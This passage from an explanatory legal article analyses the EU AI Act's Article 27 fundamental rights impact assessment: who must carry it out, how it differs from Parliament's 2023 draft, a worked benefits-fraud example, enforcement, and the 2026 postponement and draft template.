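Whether a private hospital with a public healthcare role must carry out an assessment depends on the software. It must assess a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first, because Annex III lists emergency triage. An AI tool that reads scans is usually high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical device, not because Annex III lists it, so Article 27 does not cover it. It is less clear whether the hospital must assess AI it uses to hire nurses. Read literally, the article covers all Annex III uses by entities that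 provide public services, including hiring. A hospital could argue that recruitment is not the public service it provides, and the recital's focus on tasks in the public interest gives that argument some support.

The water utility's exemption likewise depends on what it uses AI for. Annex III lists AI safety components in water supply under critical infrastructure, which every version exempted from the assessment. A publicly owned utility that screens job applicants with AI would have to assess that system if it counts as a body governed by public law. The Act doesn't define that term either, but EU procurement law uses it for bodies that serve a non-commercial general need and that the state mostly finances or controls. Many city utilities would meet that test. For a privately owned utility, the duty would depend on whether supplying water is a public service in the sense of recital 96,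 which does not mention water supply.

These deployers have to carry out the assessment only if the system is high-risk. Under Article 6, a provider can conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. In their September letter, civil society groups warned that when a provider exempts its system, the deployer's obligations disappear as well. The final text limits this problem by requiring providers to register such systems, allowing authorities to overrule them, and always treating systems that profile people as high-risk. The profiling rule should keep most systems that score borrowers or rank claimants subject to the assessment. According to Verfassungsblog, companies were still likely to stretch the exceptions, and authorities would probably lack the staff to check.

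### Whether others may go further

Mantelero considers the scope narrow but notes that nothing prevents wider use of the assessment. Gill-Pedro gives the fullest legal argument for the same view. He argues that the Act sets a single standard for providers, which member states may neither lower nor raise, but only a minimum standard for the deployer's assessment, which they may raise.

He starts from the purpose of the single market. Providers need uniform rules because they cannot build a different product for each country, but the Act does not entitle them to customers. He argues that a public authority that is free not to buy a system is also free to study it more thoroughly before deciding. He compares providers to Swedish meat producers, who would like people to eat meat but have no claim against a university that adds vegetarian dishes to its menu.

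To fit this into case law, Gill-Pedro uses *Keck*, a 1993 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court distinguished rules about a product itself, such as its composition or packaging, from rules about how traders may sell it, such as shop opening hours. Rules of the second kind, called selling arrangements, generally do not restrict free trade if they affect domestic and foreign goods equally. Gill-Pedro treats an authority's decision about deployment as equivalent to a selling arrangement, and therefore as largely outside EU law.

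In his first example, a local authority wants to use an AI spam filter but worries that it might hide emails from people who are suicidal or mentally ill. The filter is a minimal-risk system that requires no assessment, but the authority may carry one out anyway. In his second example, a planning authority that has to assess a system's effects on natural persons may also consider the effects on businesses that submit applications.

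The main obstacle is recital 1, under which the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. Gill-Pedro answers that an authority deciding for itself acts as a consumer and restricts no one else. This is persuasive for a single town hall, but less so for a national law that orders every public body to carry out an extended assessment, which looks more like the state regulating use. He accepts that his conclusion may fail if authorities coordinate their decisions in ways that divide the market or protect domestic firms, and that it does not cover a complete ban. An authority that deploys a system covered by Article 27 must still meet the article's minimum requirements. The Court of Justice has not yet considered any of this and may not do so soon, because the 2026 amendments covered in EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) postponed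 the duties for many Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

Gill-Pedro confines his argument to public bodies, so it does little for people whom a private recruiter's software rejects. The recruiter may assess its system voluntarily, but recital 1 would be an obstacle for a member state that wanted to make the assessment compulsory. Article 2(11), which Gill-Pedro mentions in a footnote, lets member states keep or adopt rules more favourable to workers where employers use AI. A government could try to base a compulsory assessment for private employers on that clause, but it would first have to show that "workers" includes people who have only applied for a job.

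## What the assessment contains and what it obliges a deployer to do

Parliament's Article 29a of June 2023, which Lawrence-Archer reprints, set out what the assessment should contain, whom the deployer should consult, what it should publish and when it should abandon a system. Article 27, as printed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps most of the required contents but fewer of the other rules.

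| Step | Parliament's Article 29a (June 2023) | Adopted Article 27 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the deployer will use the system for | The processes in which the deployer will use it, in line with the provider's intended purpose | Kept, with more detail |
| Place and time | Geographic and temporal scope | Period and frequency of use | Place dropped, frequency added |
| People | Categories of people likely to be affected | The same | Kept |
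| Legal check | Verify compliance with fundamental rights law | None | Dropped |
| Harm | Foreseeable impact on fundamental rights, and specific risks for marginalised or vulnerable people | Specific risks of harm to the people identified, using the provider's information | Weakened |
| Environment | Foreseeable adverse impact | None | Dropped |
| Mitigation | Detailed plan to mitigate the harm | Measures to take if the risks materialise | Weakened |
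| Oversight and complaints | Human oversight, complaint handling and redress | Human oversight, internal governance and complaint mechanisms | Mostly kept |
| No workable plan | Do not use the system; inform the provider and the authority | None | Dropped |
| Consultation | Involve representatives of affected people; six weeks to respond; SMEs exempt | None; recital 96 suggests it | Dropped as a duty |
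| Notification | Notify the authority during the assessment; SMEs exempt | Send the authority the results on a template; SMEs included | Strengthened |
| Publication | Summary from public authorities and "gatekeeper" platforms | None here; Article 49 makes public authorities register a summary | Kept for most public authorities |
| Later changes | New assessment | Update the information | Weakened |

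The most important element lost from the assessment was probably the legal check. Parliament wanted deployers to verify, before using a system, that the planned use complied with EU and national law on fundamental rights. Equality and data protection law still apply, but under Article 27 a deployer can describe every risk accurately and complete the assessment without deciding or recording whether the use is lawful.

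The final list is also vague about what counts as harm. None of the six items in Article 27(1) mentions fundamental rights, though the opening sentence does. Item (d) requires only "specific risks of harm". Recital 96 refers to harm to people's fundamental rights, so a court would probably read item (d) that way. But an official who works from the list alone might write about delays and inconvenience without considering which right is at stake.

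### The six elements in a benefits office

Suppose a city buys software that scores benefit claims for the likelihood of fraud and passes the highest scores to an investigator, who can stop or reclaim payments. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the city has to assess this one. Under Article 27(1) it would record:

- (a) where the software fits into its work: a clerk enters the claim, the software scores it overnight, and an investigator opens the flagged files the next morning. The city must also check that the provider sells the software for this purpose.
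- (b) how long and how often it will use the software, for example on every new claim for two years, with a monthly run over all current recipients.
- (c) who is likely to be affected. That means claimants, but also partners and children who live on the same payment.
- (d) what could go wrong for them. An honest family could lose a month's rent while an investigator looks into its file, or the software could flag people born abroad more often than others with similar claims.
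- (e) how staff will oversee the software, following the provider's instructions: who reviews a flag, what that person sees, and whether they have time to disagree with it.
- (f) what the city will do if the harm occurs, including who can suspend the software and how a claimant can complain.

Most of the deployer's effort goes into (d). Suppose the provider reports that its software catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If the city handles 20,000 claims and 1% are fraudulent, the software will flag 160 fraudulent claims and 990 honest ones, so about 86% of the flagged claims will be honest. If 10% are fraudulent, it will flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 900 honest ones, and the honest share falls to 36%. These invented figures illustrate the campaigners' point about context. The risk to claimants depends on both the software's error rates, which the provider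 knows, and the city's fraud rate, which the city knows or can estimate.

Parliament's text would have required more of the city. It would have had to name the districts where it planned to use the software, check the plan against non-discrimination law, address vulnerable claimants such as disabled people separately, and consider the environmental impact. Then it would have had to notify organisations such as an equality body, try to involve representatives of claimants, and allow six weeks for replies. A claimants' association might have pointed out that people paid by the hour report a different income every month, which the software could wrongly treat as a sign of dishonesty.

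### What the deployer must do with the findings

If the city could not produce a detailed plan to mitigate the risks, Article 29a(2) barred it from using the software. The city also had to tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, and the authority had to take this into account when investigating systems that presented a risk. Article 27 has no such rule, so the city can record that the software flags too many honest families, explain how they can complain, and still use it.

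The lost rule was weaker than it sounds, though. Article 29a did not say how much harm a plan had to remove, and a deployer determined to use a system could nearly always write some plan. Part of the rule also survives in Article 26(5), which requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system and alert the provider and the authority if they have reason to think that using it, even according to the instructions, presents a risk to fundamental rights. A city whose own assessment predicted serious discrimination would find it hard to claim later that it had no such reason. But Article 26(5) covers the monitoring of systems already in use, so the city might not act until the first families have lost money.

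The duty to consult was weakened more. Recital 96 says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, especially in the public sector, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. This leaves the choice to the deployer. Parliament had also qualified the duty in its own version, which asked deployers to involve representatives "to best extent possible" and let SMEs opt out.

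Article 27(3) is stricter on notification than Parliament's version, which required a notice but did not say that the assessment itself had to go with it. Every deployer covered by the article, large or small, must send its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems. The authority does not have to approve the assessment or reply, and the article sets no waiting period. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed a system onto the market early under Article 46(1), for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health.

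Parliament's text and Article 27 both tie the assessment to the first use of a system, and both let a deployer reuse an earlier assessment, its own or a provider's, "in similar cases". If the city later extended its fraud software from housing benefit to disability benefit, Parliament's text could have required a new assessment, while Article 27(2) requires the city to update whatever has changed. Under both texts, the duty depends on whether the deployer "considers" that something has changed, so a careless deployer could easily fail to act. Article 27 does not specify whether the deployer must send the update to the authority.

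### What the public can see

Parliament's paragraph on publication applied to public authorities and to gatekeepers, the very large online platforms that the EU designates under its Digital Markets Act. The final Act left out the gatekeepers and moved the rule for public authorities to Article 49, which requires them to register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database. Under the 2024 wording of Annex VIII, the entry must include a summary of the assessment's findings. A resident could therefore look up the city's fraud software and read the summary. Private deployers acting for themselves do not have to register, so a bank's customer could not find such a summary there for a credit-scoring system.

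For policing, migration, asylum and border control, the register has a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Under Article 49(4), deployers in these areas enter only their contact details, those of the person who submits the entry, and a link to the provider's entry. They do not enter the summary of the assessment, so it is missing even from the secure section. Article 29a(5), by contrast, made no exception for police or migration offices.

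These authorities must still send the full assessment to their market surveillance authority, which in these fields will usually be the data protection authority. Under Article 77, equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation that the Act requires. Since July 2026 they have had to send these requests through the market surveillance authority. According to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, that authority should answer without undue delay, and the bodies keep any other powers to ask a deployer directly. Equality bodies can therefore obtain some of the evidence they asked for in 2023, provided they know that a system exists.

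### Live facial recognition

The assessment has the most force where police want to identify people in public places from live camera images. Article 5 bans this except for a few purposes, such as searching for missing persons. Even for those purposes, Article 5(2) allows the use to be authorised only if the police have completed the assessment under Article 27 and registered the system. In an urgent case they may register afterwards, and they may start before a judge or independent authority has given permission, as long as they request it within 24 hours. The Act does not allow them to delay the assessment in the same way, so a police force that might need the technology in an emergency has to complete the assessment in advance.

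Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. On its wording, the police have needed an assessment for this purpose since that date, although Article 27 does not yet bind anyone else.

### Whether a deployer can be fined

Article 99(4) of the Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the articles it lists. In the 2024 text, the list includes Article 26, which contains most of the deployer's other duties, but omits Article 27. A bank can therefore be fined under Article 99(4) for ignoring its provider's instructions, but not for failing to carry out the assessment of its credit-scoring system.

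Article 27 can still be enforced despite the omission. Article 99(1) tells member states to lay down penalties for infringements of the Act, so a national parliament could add one for Article 27. The market surveillance authority can demand documents and order corrections, and anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to it. Public authorities also have an indirect reason to comply, because Article 26(8) requires them to register, and a city with no assessment cannot enter the required summary of its findings. Member states decide, however, whether their public authorities can be fined. A missing assessment could lead to a very large fine in only one setting, live facial recognition, which is also one of the rarest. A breach of the ban on it falls into the highest band, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

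### Verdicts and first trials

In June 2023, ECNL called Parliament's text a big win. Ten months later, in EDRi's *Packed with loopholes* (2024), it joined the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Civic Forum in naming weak standards for the assessment as one of five flaws in the Act. They judged the Act's safeguards for fundamental rights "insufficient to prevent abuses". The changes to the legal check, the mitigation plan and consultation support that judgment, but the stricter rule on notification fits it less well.

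ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions that had campaigned for wider coverage, was more hopeful. It welcomed Article 27 and the promised template, and asked the Commission to consult the public on the template and write guidance on how to do an assessment. In making these requests, ENNHRI treated the thin wording as a problem that good implementation could partly repair.

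Evidence from practice suggests that deployers will need the help. *Hochrisiko-KI* (2025), a press release from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), presents a study based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. Many of those working with high-risk systems did not know how to assess or reduce the risks to rights systematically. The agency singled out job applications and social benefits as sensitive areas. We can't estimate from interviews what share of all deployers lack this knowledge, but the people interviewed work with such systems, and the knowledge many of them lacked is basic.

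CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, reported similar problems in pilot assessments in the public and private sectors. The assessments fell short of a minimum standard in process and results. They lacked measurable indicators of harm and effective mitigation plans, and affected groups took little or no part. Private organisations in particular tended to define the scope narrowly. The participants nevertheless moved towards agreement that an assessment should be "a reflective and participatory process, not a formal checklist", a view closer to Article 29a than to Article 27.

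### Methods for rating the risks

Article 27 does not explain how to judge the size of a risk. Mantelero (2026) gives the most developed answer in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, ethics advice for researchers applying for EU funding. As Rijo (2026) describes the procedure in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor takes each right separately and judges the likelihood and severity of harm. Likelihood depends on the probability of harm and the number of people exposed to it, and severity on its gravity and the effort needed to undo it. The two are combined to rate the risk to that right as low, medium, high or very high.

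Mantelero does not turn these levels into numbers or average them across rights. In the benefits office, a very high risk of discrimination would stay very high even if the city stored its data perfectly, whereas an average would have lowered the result to "medium". The method still depends on judgement, but the judgement is about how serious the harm is. Two assessors could disagree, for example, about whether a month without rent money is a high or a very high harm.

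The guidance has no legal force for deployers and says that it is not official EU guidance. Its content is also a little older than its publication date suggests. Rijo noticed that the author last consulted the cited websites between January and May 2024, and that the guidance does not mention the 2026 amendments. Its annexes should still be useful to a city or a bank, because they give examples of AI affecting rights under 35 articles of the EU Charter and work through a case.

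Other tools suggest that the task is manageable for a willing organisation. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the Catalan data protection authority has released free desktop software that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a combined form for data protection and fundamental rights, is 64 pages long. A large city could manage a form of that length, but for a small private school it gives some support to the old complaint about cost.

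### The new date and the draft template

The Digital Omnibus postponed the application of Article 27 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for all Annex III systems. Recital 40 attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards mostly concern providers, but a deployer needs the provider's information to carry out its own assessment and an authority to send that assessment to, so it made some sense to postpone both sets of obligations together. Within Article 27, the Official Journal shows changes only to paragraph 4, on data protection assessments, and paragraph 5, on the template. The six elements of the assessment and the rules on updating and notification are unchanged from 2024.

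Some deployers may not have to comply even then. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the 2026 regulation, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A bank that adopts an unchanged credit-scoring product in 2028, two years after its first sale, could argue that it does not have to carry out an assessment. The argument might fail, because the recital is mainly about giving providers time. For systems meant for public authorities, the 2024 text ended the exemption on 2 August 2030.

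On 16 November 2026 the Commission published its draft template, which the AI Office wrote with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so they cover the same six elements as the benefits office example above. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

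Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, which meets ENNHRI's request for public consultation, although the draft was already finished. The AI Office invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. If too many volunteered, it promised to choose a balance of sectors, sizes and member states. Volunteers are likely to be better prepared than the average deployer, so a smooth trial would be weak evidence that the template works for organisations like those in the agency's interviews that did not know where to start.
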